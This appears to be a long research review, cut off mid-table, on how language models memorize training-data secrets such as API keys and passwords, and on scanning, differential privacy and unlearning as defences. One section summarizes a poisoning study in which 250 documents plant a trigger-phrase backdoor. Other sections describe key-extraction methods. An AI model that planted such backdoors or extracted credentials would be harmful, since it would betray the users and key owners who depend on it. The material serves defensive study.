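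*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) replaces the random string with invented facts in ordinary prose, which are harder to filter out than random strings. An author can check whether the finished chatbot learned these facts by asking it about them, without access to its probabilities.

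## How repetition, corpus size, model size and timing decide what is memorized

A model is far more likely to recite a random string that occurs a thousand times in its training set than one that occurs once, even though both are equally random. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, using GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile. They gave each model the start of a training passage and checked whether it produced exactly the next 50 tokens. The share of passages continued correctly grew roughly with the logarithm of the model's size, the number of copies and the length of the prompt. A tenfold increase in model size raised it by 19 percentage points. The largest model correctly continued 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token one.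 These percentages come from a sample that deliberately contained a lot of repeated text. The same model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that models memorize less when developers first remove repeated passages, and Kandpal and colleagues studied in 2022 how the number of copies affects what models emit. The GPT-Neo results are consistent with this work. The models rarely recited passages that had only a few copies, but they sometimes did, so deduplication reduces memorization without preventing it entirely.

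All this work relied on copies that were already in the data. Text that people copy often, such as a licence or a web page template, may also be easy to predict, so it is hard to tell whether a model reproduces it because of repetition or predictability. To separate the two, researchers insert new text into the training data a known number of times.

### A single exposure

Can a model memorize a passage it has seen only once? Jing Huang and colleagues first looked for natural examples in Pythia 6.9B. Of the memorized sequences in their sample, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples, which works out at about 30 times over the whole training run. They examined the other 6% by hand and found that the apparent one-time memories had other explanations:

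| Type of sequence | Share | Why the model could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The prompt usually supplied the parts that vary |
| Variant | 21% | The data held other versions with different spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Pattern | 17% | The text continued a numbered list or repeated itself |
| Composition | 8% | The text combined common patterns by a rule visible in the prompt |

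In some cases, a version of the model saved before the sequence appeared in training could already produce it. A random string follows no template or pattern, so if a model reproduces one that seems to occur only once, the most likely explanation is that someone missed the other copies.

The researchers then tested single exposure. They took two partly trained Pythia models, inserted a new passage into one batch and trained for 200 steps. The longest stretch the models could recite peaked 25 to 100 steps after the insertion. With 128 examples per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model recited up to about 12 tokens of ordinary text on average. The average peak for shuffled text was about 5 tokens, regardless of model or batch size. If a tokenizer splits the digits of the invented key into 16 tokens, 5 tokens would cover less than a third of them.

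Even these figures are probably too high for normal training. The recalled stretches of ordinary text got shorter as the batch size grew, and Pythia's pretraining used batches of 1,024. The test also started with a fresh optimizer, the part of the training procedure that scales each update using earlier ones. The researchers note that this gives the first few batches too much influence, and the passage was in the first batch.

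The evidence suggests that models of this size very rarely recite an arbitrary string after seeing it once. A more sensitive test can still detect a single exposure, as Bordt and Pawelczyk showed with their rare-token canaries.

### The Hubble models

The most thorough controlled experiment so far is *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a set of open models built for studying memorization. The eight main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each combination of model and corpus size has a standard model and a *perturbed* one, whose training data also contains inserted book passages, encyclopedia articles, biographies, chats and test questions.

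Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each inserted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some smaller datasets used only powers of 16. They also removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions, so the counts should be accurate. Because the assignment was random, the texts with 256 copies were on average no simpler than those with none, so any consistent difference in how well a model memorizes them must come from the number of copies. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

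The table shows how well loss alone distinguishes inserted texts from texts that were left out, for the models trained on 500 billion tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
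| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores for a single copy were close to chance. The standard 8B model, which never saw any of these texts, scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on the same comparisons, so a score of 0.54 is weak evidence of memorization. From 16 copies on, the larger model, which is eight times the size of the smaller one, scored clearly higher. It did about as well with 16 copies as the smaller model did with 64.

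Depth had a smaller effect. Among three models of about 1.2 billion parameters, the 32-layer model memorized slightly more than the 16-layer model, and the 8-layer model memorized less.

The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss on encyclopedia passages with 4 copies in its training data than on unseen passages, but it produced exact continuations more often only at 16 copies.

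### Dilution by a larger corpus

Each inserted text appeared the same number of times in the 100-billion-token corpus as in the 500-billion-token corpus. On nearly all tests, adding copies increased memorization less in the models trained on the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues call this *dilution* and conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus.

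The spacing of the copies may explain this. Training on the smaller corpus took 48,000 updates, so a text with 16 copies came up about once every 3,000 updates. Training on the larger corpus took 238,500 updates, so it came up about once every 15,000. The longer gaps leave more time for the interference from other data that Eichin and colleagues measured.

With only two corpus sizes, the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not whether it is proportional. If only relative frequency mattered, a corpus five times as large would require five times as many copies for the same degree of memorization. Commercial training sets are also much larger. Meta's Llama 3, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times the larger Hubble corpus.

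Dilution also depends on the number of copies staying fixed, as it did in Hubble, where the researchers controlled it. A developer who collects five times as many web pages may also collect five times as many copies of a widely shared string, which would leave its relative frequency unchanged. A larger corpus reduces memorization most for strings that occur in only one or two places.

### Early and late copies

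Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts only during one half or one quarter of training. The final model had not memorized the texts when all the copies came in the first quarter. It had memorized more when they came in the last quarter than when the same copies were spread over the whole run.

In saved versions of the four models with quarter-length windows, memorization of the texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were coming in, peaked when the last one had passed, and then declined. Every model had learned the texts but gradually forgot them without more copies. Jing Huang and colleagues saw the same decline on a smaller scale in the steps after their single insertion.

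Squeezing the copies into a quarter of training changes their timing but also makes them four times as dense, so comparing them with evenly spread copies mixes two effects. Comparing the first quarter with the last avoids this problem. Larger updates can't explain why late copies had more effect, since the learning rate had dropped to about a quarter of its peak by the start of the last quarter. The low learning rate might help preserve the texts, though, because later updates do less to overwrite them.

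Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training. This is of limited use for protecting secrets, because a developer who knows where a secret is can delete it. It makes more sense for whole sources. A developer could train on raw web pages and code first, and on carefully cleaned text last. The order helps only if the early data isn't repeated later, so it offers less protection in a run that passes over the same data several times.

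Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite earlier work in which a partly trained version of a model was a better predictor of what the finished model would memorize than smaller, fully trained models were. They suggest that developers who see a model starting to memorize sensitive text could change the remaining training data.

In these experiments, a model is said to have forgotten a text when it fails particular tests. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds, so a better prompt might still recover information about a text that the model no longer recites.

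### Random identifiers in biographies

One set of insertions in Hubble directly tests memorization of random strings. Wei and colleagues invented people and used a template to write a short biography of each. Each biography gives a nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, e-mail address and occupation, and ends with a UUID, a randomly generated identifier. A standard random UUID has 122 random bits.

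The other details are, to varying degrees, easier to guess than the identifier. Even the standard models, which never saw the biographies, could often infer a nationality from a name. The perturbed models had learned the template, so they gave unseen biographies higher probability than the standard models did. Neither the name nor the template helps a model predict the identifier.

In some tests the model had to generate the missing detail, and others compared its loss on several candidates, one of them correct. The prompts contained varying amounts of the biography. All of them included the person's name, so the results compare the identifiers with e-mail addresses and other details but not with names.

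Prompted with the whole preceding biography, the models could generate the UUIDs of people whose biographies had many copies. They could also pick the right UUID from a list of ten. With a shorter prompt, the models did worse on most details the later they came in the biography, but they had a high success rate on the UUIDs, which came last. When the prompt contained only the person's name, no model could generate the UUID, though the models still generated e-mail addresses with high accuracy. After a short introduction, the occupation was the hardest detail to pick from a list, with an accuracy below 50%, although it is an ordinary word or phrase.

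Choosing one of ten candidates takes only 3.3 bits of information, while writing out the whole identifier takes nearly all 122. This difference can't fully explain the failure, since the same models produced the full UUID when given the full biography. Wei and colleagues found that in the failed answers, the models continued with a generic statement about the person and never started on an identifier. The models seem to have stored the UUID as the continuation of a particular text rather than as a fact about a person. Similarly, Speicher and colleagues found that models use the last few tokens of a random string to find their place in it.

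Varying the text around a fact may loosen this dependence. Wei and colleagues trained two more models on paraphrases of each biography, with the same personal details, instead of identical copies. With many copies, the 8B model trained on paraphrases recovered details from the name alone better than the one trained on identical copies. When the prompt gave everything except the missing detail, the paraphrase-trained model did worse, picking the right answer 89% of the time instead of 100%. A key that appears in fifty different programs might likewise be recoverable from more prompts than one that appears in fifty copies of the same file, but no one has tested this with keys.

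### The 250 poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports results that seem at first to contradict dilution. The study used a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that someone puts into a model by adding documents to its training data. The model wrote normally until a trigger phrase appeared, then produced random text.

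Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, usually on 20 tokens per parameter. Adding 250 poisoned documents was enough to create a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor was about equally strong in both, though it should have been much weaker in the larger model if relative frequency alone decided the outcome.

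The backdoor is a rule that noise follows a certain phrase, and a model can learn it without storing any of the random strings. Each of the 250 poisoned documents contained different random text, so the model saw each string once but the rule 250 times. To follow the rule, a model has to recognize the phrase and then spread its probability over many tokens. Every random token in the 250 documents trains it to do this, as in the guessing phase that Speicher and colleagues observed. Storing a 128-bit key is harder, because the model has to learn each digit separately and training on other keys doesn't help.

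The backdoor experiment measured only whether the model's output turned into noise, so it doesn't show whether any of the 250 random passages could be recovered. It also doesn't show how many copies of a key a model needs to memorize it, because a rule may need more or fewer examples than a string needs copies, depending on the rule, the string and the test.

The two results may also be compatible because the models in the main backdoor experiment grew along with the corpus. The 13-billion-parameter model had about 22 times as many parameters as the smallest and was trained on about 22 times as much text. In Hubble, larger models needed fewer copies and larger corpora required more, so the two effects would partly cancel if both grew together. Dilution would then protect best when developers train a model of fixed size on more text, as they did with the small Llama models.

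But this can't be the whole explanation. Souly and colleagues also trained models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on double the usual amount of text, and this fourfold change in clean data had little effect on the backdoor. In Hubble, a fivefold increase in corpus size visibly weakened the memorization of particular texts. The measurements may explain part of the contrast. Souly and colleagues counted the backdoor as successful once perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 50, and it typically rose by more than 200, so the backdoor could weaken somewhat and still count as successful. Nobody has yet inserted a fixed random string and a backdoor into the same models and varied the corpus size for both.

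The experiments all show that learned material can fade. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia 6.9B to insert a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed, but three runs were too few to reveal a pattern.

The model also needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of separate updates is what matters, which would fit the weak results for BLOOM hashes concentrated in a single document. A thousand copies of a string in one log file might therefore lead to less memorization than a hundred copies in separate files.

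### Near-duplicates

So far, "copy" has meant an exact copy. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much *near-duplicates*, passages that match except for a few tokens, contribute to memorization. They inserted 100-token canaries written by a language model, along with altered versions, into the training data of four open models. They then calculated how many exact copies would have made the original canary equally easy to detect by membership inference. The table gives the value of one altered version, where 1 equals an exact copy.

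| Change to the 100-token canary | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| Pieces of 20 tokens scattered through the data | 0.48 |

The last three rows are for GPT-Neo 1.3B. The model learned more from pieces that appeared together with noise between them than from the same pieces in unrelated places, so it must have connected them across the noise. Altered versions were only slightly more effective when the replacement tokens fitted the meaning than when they were random, so the contribution comes mainly from shared tokens rather than shared meaning. This matters for random strings because they have no meaning to share.

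Near-duplicates often survive deduplication. A common method for removing exact duplicates sorts all positions in the corpus by the text that follows them, which puts repeated passages next to each other in the list. It then removes any stretch of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once. This method misses copies that differ every 40 tokens, because no identical stretch is 50 tokens long.

*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier version of the work, tested this by fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 books, each containing ten versions of a different canary. With ten exact copies, membership inference scored 0.90 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. With four tokens replaced in each of the other nine versions, it still scored 0.87, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. If the four replacements were evenly spaced, the versions usually shared no stretch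 long enough for the 50-token rule to remove.

Other methods compare whole documents and remove very similar ones. This catches a lightly edited page, but not a passage repeated in two otherwise different pages. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a public training collection whose makers had already removed similar documents. They found that a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, about 3,000 additional near-duplicates with up to 10% of the tokens changed. If each near-duplicate contributes 0.6 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, and these contributions add up, the near-duplicates contribute more in total than the exact copies. This is only a rough guide because the experiments used far fewer versions.

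Among the repeated sequences that Shilov and colleagues collected from the Pile, almost 30% had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens replaced, and 10% had at least as many near-duplicates as exact copies. Counting only exact copies, as was done for the GPT-Neo curves, can therefore make memorization seem to need fewer repetitions than it does. This should affect Hubble less, because its researchers removed overlapping documents before inserting their own text.

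Deduplication with a 50-token limit can miss every copy of a credential. The invented key is 40 characters long, so it is at most 40 tokens. If a hundred programmers paste it into a hundred different programs, the files may share no stretch of 50 tokens and may be too different from each other to count as near-duplicates. All hundred copies of the key then stay in the training data, each in a separate document and probably in a separate update. To find them, a developer has to search for the key itself.

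## API keys and passwords in training data

The company Truffle Security scanned the December 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, for secrets such as API keys and passwords. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that 2.76 million of the snapshot's 2.67 billion pages, about one in a thousand, contained a working secret. The scanner counted a secret only if the service it belonged to accepted it. Far more strings looked like secrets but failed this test. The title names DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, because it trains on Common Crawl, but Truffle Security did not have access to DeepSeek's own training set.

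Those pages contained only 11,908 different secrets, so the average secret occurred on at least 230 pages. The average is high because a few secrets appeared very often, while 37% occurred on only one page each. One key for WalkScore, a service that rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Counts this high can occur when a software firm uses the same key on every website it builds for clients.

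Because memorization depends strongly on repetition, a few of these keys are at high risk of being memorized and most are at low risk. In the Hubble experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens showed almost no sign of memorizing texts that appeared once, but clear signs of memorizing biographies that appeared 16 times. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the WalkScore key's 57,029 copies would be about as frequent as 1,900 copies in Hubble's. If memorization depends on relative frequency, a large model should memorize that key easily and retain almost no trace of the roughly 4,400 keys that each appear on only one page.

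The counts in a finished training set will differ from these. Most developers keep only the readable text of a web page, which removes many keys because site builders often put them in HTML forms and JavaScript. Deduplication removes more copies. But developers combine many Common Crawl snapshots, and a page that stays online can enter the data again with each one.

The most widely copied keys are the least secret. Anyone can read the WalkScore key in the source of the pages that contain it, so an attacker gains little from a model that outputs it. A model adds more risk if the original page has since disappeared or if the training data was never public.

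Source code is the other main place where secrets leak. *How Bad Can It Git?*, by Meli, McNiece and Reaves, was the first large-scale study of secrets on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and examined billions of files. It found credentials in more than 100,000 repositories and thousands of new ones every day, according to *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) by Zhao, Jiang and colleagues.

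### Real keys and invented keys

A model learns the format of a service's keys much more easily than any particular key. Google's API keys, for example, consist of the prefix `AIza` followed by 35 characters from a set of 64. A model asked to complete a line of code that needs such a key can write a string that has the right prefix, length and characters but is not a key Google ever issued.

The first studies of code assistants were hard to interpret. In 2023, Niu and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot prompts designed to bring out private information, and 43 of the prompts (about 8%) did so, according to *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (2024). A year later, Yizhan Huang and colleagues obtained 2,702 credentials from Copilot and 129 from Amazon's CodeWhisperer. These totals include both real and invented credentials.

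Comparing the output with published code separates real keys from invented ones. The random part of a Google key has 35 × 6 = 210 bits, so a model that knows only the format has practically no chance of producing a published key. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, used this check to study how a model's probabilities differ between real and invented keys. They took public code files that contained one of six kinds of key, removed the key and had StarCoder2-15B, an open code model, fill the gap. They counted a key as real if the service accepted it, or if it appeared on GitHub and was not just a documentation example.

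In real keys, the first few tokens had low probabilities, but the probabilities then rose quickly. By the tenth token, they were above 0.9 in all 100 real Google keys. In invented keys, they stayed scattered between 0 and 0.9, and the text tended to become repetitive, for example by repeating the same two characters. The low start in real keys would be expected if the model had memorized many keys with the same prefix. Identifying one key among a thousand takes about 10 bits, and two or three characters usually provide enough information.

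Nie and colleagues then tested five code models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on 1,200 other files. With their most effective method, 45% of the 6,000 outputs looked like valid keys and 18% were real keys. At least 60% of the plausible keys were therefore invented. The number of real keys ranged from 95 to 358 per model. The largest group was test keys issued by the payment company Stripe, so the total overstates the possible damage.

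The prompts also came from files that contained the keys, and the models had probably trained on many of these files. Ordinary users rarely supply such precise context. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) treats the two situations as separate risks and tests the open model OLMo for both.

### How tokenizers split keys

The models also typically produced real keys in tokens of several characters, while they often spelled invented keys one character at a time. A likely reason is that the tokenizer always splits a given key the same way in training, and a model that has memorized the key reproduces those tokens.

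The chunks come from *byte-pair encoding*, the usual method for building a tokenizer. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text. In ordinary code this produces long tokens. In random strings, most tokens are single characters, but some are longer because the characters happen to form a common combination. *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a key in which the letters "cut" form a single token.

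Chen and colleagues argue that this makes some secrets especially easy to memorize, an effect they call *gibberish bias*. From a sample of 240,000 training sequences, they collected the 847 that OLMo 1B continued perfectly and judged by hand that 102 of them were random-looking secrets. These strings had higher entropy than other text when measured by how often each character occurs (6.1 bits compared with 4.7), but lower entropy when measured by tokens (8.1 bits compared with 11.2). Yizhan Huang and colleagues proposed an Entropy-Memorization Law, under which text with lower token entropy is easier to memorize.

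The 102 strings are good evidence that even a small model recites random-looking text, but low token entropy is a doubtful explanation. Tokenization is reversible, so a 128-bit key still has 128 bits for the model to store after a tokenizer has split it. The entropy comparison also depends on sample size, because the secrets contained only 1,047 different tokens, which limits their entropy to about 10 bits, while the other text contained 47,945. Since all the secrets came from text the model had memorized, the study cannot show whether low token entropy distinguishes them from secrets the model did not memorize. Frequent repetition might explain the 102 strings just as well.

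Chen and colleagues predict that larger vocabularies will make the bias worse. In their test, growing the vocabulary from about 39,000 to 94,000 tokens lowered the token entropy of secrets only slightly, from 75.9% to 74.6% of the token entropy of other text. They propose splitting secrets into single characters, but have not tested whether models then memorize fewer secrets.

### Passwords written by models

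People also ask models to make up passwords, and coding agents do so on their own when they set up a database or server. *Vibe Password Generation*, a report by the AI security company Irregular, measured how predictable such passwords are in models from around the start of 2026.

Given the prompt "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords, one of them 18 times. A random 16-character password drawn from a set of 70 characters has 98 bits of entropy. Irregular estimated the entropy of Claude's at about 27 bits by adding up the variation at each position. The most common password is even weaker than this estimate suggests, because its probability of 36% gives it a codelength of only 1.5 bits. An attacker who tries it first will be right more than a third of the time. None of the 50 passwords repeated a character, although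 about 84% of random ones would.

Irregular used GPT-5.2's token probabilities to estimate the entropy of a 20-character password the model generated. The password should have had more than 120 bits of entropy but had about 20, or roughly a million guesses. The model gave one of the characters a probability of 99.7%. Raising the temperature didn't help much. At the highest setting available for Claude, its most common password still appeared twice in ten attempts.

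Irregular attributes the weakness to language models being built to predict, but that can't be the whole reason. The best prediction for a random string gives every character equal probability, and sampling from that prediction would produce a much stronger password than the models write. Many of the passwords in their training data were made up by people, and later training that rewards a single good answer may narrow their choices further. An agent can avoid the problem by calling the operating system's random generator, and some of the agents tested did so. Whether they did could depend on the wording of the request. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually called a generator when asked to "generate" a password, but wrote the password itself when asked to "suggest" one.

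Irregular searched GitHub for password fragments typical of particular models and found dozens of files containing them. Attackers could use lists of such passwords, and the files may also end up in the training data of later models.

They also complicate the search for memorized keys. Zhao and colleagues report that three deployed models returned six keys in the right format: three from Qwen3-27B, one from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. All six matched public code on GitHub. Memorization would explain the matches, but the models could also have invented the keys. If a model has favourite invented keys, as it has favourite passwords, many programmers will receive the same one and some will publish it. A match is therefore convincing evidence of memorization only if the file is older than the model's training data, and Zhao and colleagues give no dates for the matching files.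 For ethical reasons, they did not test whether the keys worked. They also don't say how many attempts the six keys took, so we can't estimate from this result how often deployed models leak keys.

### Secrets in fine-tuning data

Companies often fine-tune models on private code, emails or support conversations. The risk per secret is higher than in pretraining because the dataset is small and the model usually trains on it several times. In a controlled test, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on code snippets that each contained a working key, with 100 keys from each of five providers. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and two were specialized for code. When prompted with altered versions of the snippets, the models revealed between 28 and 44 of every 100 keys on average in their most probable continuation. The number ranged from 3 to 59 depending on the model and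 the provider.

How much a model stores also depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues compared two methods on the same small adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to predict the tokens of a given answer. *GRPO*, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each question (eight in this experiment) and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Correct answers scored 1 and all others scored 0.

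Tan and colleagues trained an adapter mainly to read a detail from a personnel record in the prompt. They also planted training questions about secret codes whose answers were in no prompt, so the model could answer them only from memory. The table shows how many bits of each secret the adapter stored after three passes over the data.

| Secret | Bits it contains | Copies in the data | Stored by supervised training | Stored by GRPO |
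|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit code | 6.6 | 4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Two-digit code | 6.6 | 16 or 64 | Almost all | 0 |
| Eight-digit number | 26.4 | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Eight-digit number | 26.4 | 4 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Eight-digit number | 26.4 | 16 | 23.8 | 0 |

Supervised training stored 92% of the bits of the two-digit codes and 60% of those of the eight-digit numbers. GRPO stored none because it can only reinforce answers that the model writes. For an eight-digit number with 16 copies, the model wrote 384 answers during training, and none were correct. Even if it had guessed evenly among eight-digit numbers, its chance of writing the right one would have been about 1 in 230,000. For each two-digit code with 64 copies, it wrote 1,536 answers, and at most 10 were correct. The codelength of the code with 10 correct answers fell by only 0.48 bits, compared with 0.10 bits for codes that the model never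 guessed.

GRPO does store answers that the model already gives often. On the addition problems described earlier, GRPO stored about 57 bits about its examples, compared with about 193 for supervised training. Tan and colleagues tested only one model and an all-or-nothing reward, and they warn that other rewards might lead GRPO to store more. If an answer earned partial credit for each correct digit, the model could find a secret eight-digit number one digit at a time.

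In supervised training, whether a model memorizes a secret can depend on whether the prompt already contains it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails that each ended with a four-digit code. The target answer always included the code. When the code was also in the prompt, the models could still copy it from there after training, but they failed to recall it without the prompt, even after many repetitions. When the researchers blacked out the code in the prompt, the models could learn to recall it reliably.

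The difference arises because a model that can copy the code from the prompt already gives each digit a probability near 1, so the gradient is close to zero and the weights barely change. Without the code in the prompt, the model has to memorize it to lower the loss. The same reasoning suggests that ten copies of a key in one source file lead to much less memorization than ten copies in separate files, because after the first copy the model can copy the key from earlier in the file.

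Companies that clean their training data can also cause memorization by accident. If a filter removes a secret from the prompt but misses it in the answer, the model can no longer harmlessly copy the secret from the prompt and is trained to memorize it instead.

How many copies put a secret at risk also depends on the rest of the data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mixed planted canaries with 2 to 64 copies each, those with only two copies had clearly raised exposure in Qwen3-1.7B, and the model could recite many of those with four. When every canary had just two copies, exposure stayed at chance level. Training on many repeated codes may make a model better at memorizing rare ones, much as the models of Speicher and colleagues memorized each new random string faster. The mixed runs also contained more canary copies in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Still, it suggests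 that rare secrets are at greater risk in a dataset that also contains many repeated ones.

### Revoking keys and scanning the data

Revoking a leaked key is the most reliable defence, because the service will then reject the key no matter how many models have memorized it. But someone has to notice the leak first. All the secrets in the Common Crawl scan still worked, although they were on public web pages. Truffle Security considered it impractical to explain the problem to about 12,000 website owners, so it contacted the most affected services, and together they revoked or replaced several thousand keys. Some secrets are much harder to replace, such as identity numbers and passwords that people use on many sites.

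Scanning for secrets and masking them before training prevents the model from memorizing them. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, recommends labelling the secrets in a sample of the data by hand, training a detector on this sample, and using the detector to mask secrets in the whole dataset. The StarCoder project trained such a detector, called StarPII. A scanner for training data can tolerate many more false alarms than one that alerts website owners. It doesn't need to test whether a key works, and masking an ordinary hash by mistake does the model almost no harm.

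Scanners work best on keys with a fixed prefix and length. A password in a chat message has neither and can look like any other word, so the survey recommends also testing the trained model for memorization, which developers can do with planted canaries. Scanning can't protect a key from models that other companies have already trained on the same pages, so a developer who finds a working key should report it as well as mask it.

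### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does not require anyone to find the secrets. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in a single example, let $M$ be the training procedure, and let $S$ be any set of possible outcomes. The procedure is differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee, and $\delta$ allows a small chance that the guarantee fails. The training procedure clips gradients and adds noise, as in the canary experiments. It also tracks how much of the allowed $\varepsilon$ it has used.

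Even a weak differential privacy guarantee gives substantial protection to a 128-bit key that appears in only one example. Without that example, the model would produce the key in response to a given prompt with a probability of about $2^{-128}$. With $\varepsilon = 10$, training on the example can multiply this probability by at most $e^{10}$, or about $2^{14.4}$. The result, $2^{-113.6}$, is still negligible, so almost all of the remaining risk comes from $\delta$. The same $\varepsilon$ gives very little protection for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain person's record was in the data, because multiplying a small probability by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, can turn it into near certainty.

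Repetition weakens the guarantee. If the key appears in $k$ examples, the bound uses $k\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 10$, nine copies allow a gain of 130 bits, more than the key contains. The allowance for failure grows even faster. The guarantee is therefore strongest for keys that appear once, which models are least likely to memorize anyway. Removing duplicates before training makes the guarantee more useful.

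Catal and colleagues tested the method in December 2025 on six code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, at $\varepsilon$ values of 0.1, 1 and 10. Their guarantee applies to single code snippets. Even at $\varepsilon = 10$, the models memorized about 70% fewer software licences and almost no import statements. Memorization of control-flow code, such as loops and conditions, fell by only about 20%. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ reduced memorization only slightly further. The study did not measure memorization of keys separately.

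Protection seemed to have little effect on coding performance. On a standard set of 164 programming problems, the private models did about as well as the others, although their loss on unseen code was higher. The statistical test compared only six models, so it could have missed a modest decline. *PrivCode* (2025), which also studied private fine-tuning for code, reports that an unprotected model reproduced fragments of private information from its training data, while models trained with $\varepsilon$ of 1, 4 or 10 did not.

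Both studies applied differential privacy only to fine-tuning. The guarantee does not cover what the model learned in pretraining, so a key it memorized then can remain in its parameters.

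## Removing a memorized string after training

A company can have a leaked key revoked, but not an identity number or a home address. Retraining a large model without such data is very expensive. Unlearning methods instead change the trained model so that it behaves as if the chosen data had never been in its training set.

In small experiments, researchers can check whether removal worked by comparing the model with one trained from scratch on the same data without the string. A company that could afford this retraining could use the new model and wouldn't need unlearning. If the string is a random key, a tester can instead compare its codelength after removal with the codelengths of fresh keys in the same format, which it should match. Prose has no good substitute for the retrained model, because nobody knows how well a model that had never read a passage would predict it.

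### The correct end state

Suppose a model has memorized the invented key and encodes its 128 random bits in 3 bits. The table shows four possible results of trying to remove the key from the model.

| Codelength of the key | Codelength of fresh keys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 128 bits | Not removed, since the model still holds 125 bits |
| About 128 bits | 128 bits | Removed |
| 300 bits | 128 bits | Overshot |
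| 217 bits | 217 bits | Key removed, but the model no longer expects hexadecimal digits |

If removal overshoots, a key can end up with a higher codelength than all of 9,999 fresh keys. The chance of this would be 1 in 10,000 if the model had never seen the key, so anyone who already has the key can infer that it was in the training data and that the developer tried to remove it.

Overshooting could reveal the key. 300 bits spread evenly over 32 digits is 9.4 bits per digit, so the model gives the right digit a probability of about 1 in 660 instead of 1 in 16. Someone who knows the text before the key and can see the model's probabilities could then recover the key by taking the least likely digit at each position.

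A key's total surprisal can also match that of an unseen key when the model can still reproduce most of it. If unlearning suppresses only the first token of a 128-bit key, that token might have a surprisal of 120 bits and the rest of the key 8. The total is the expected 128 bits, but a model given the first token in its prompt will output the rest. If the first token covers two hexadecimal digits, an attacker can find it in at most 256 attempts. A proper test therefore measures each token's surprisal separately and uses several prompts.

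Early unlearning studies with planted canaries tested only for strings that remained too probable. *Learn to Forget* (2020) tracked the average exposure of 100 canaries in a small model and treated extraction as a negligible risk below 10 bits. *Forgetting Private Textual Sequences in Language Models via Leave-One-Out Ensemble* (2023) used almost the same threshold in one test, counting a five-word canary as extracted if it ranked first among 1,000 random alternatives. But canaries that a model has never seen have an average exposure of 1.44 bits, so an average of 9 would still mean that clear traces remain. An average near 0 would mean that the method had made the canaries less probable than unseen ones.

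### Gradient ascent

The most common method, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training by changing the parameters to raise the loss on the string to be removed. By the softmax formula, each step lowers the score of the correct digit by $\eta(1-p)$, where $p$ is the digit's current probability. The table compares this with ordinary training on fresh random keys in the same place in the file, which changes the score by $\eta(1/16-p)$ on average.

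| Probability of the right digit | Push from gradient ascent | Average push from fresh random keys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.93 |
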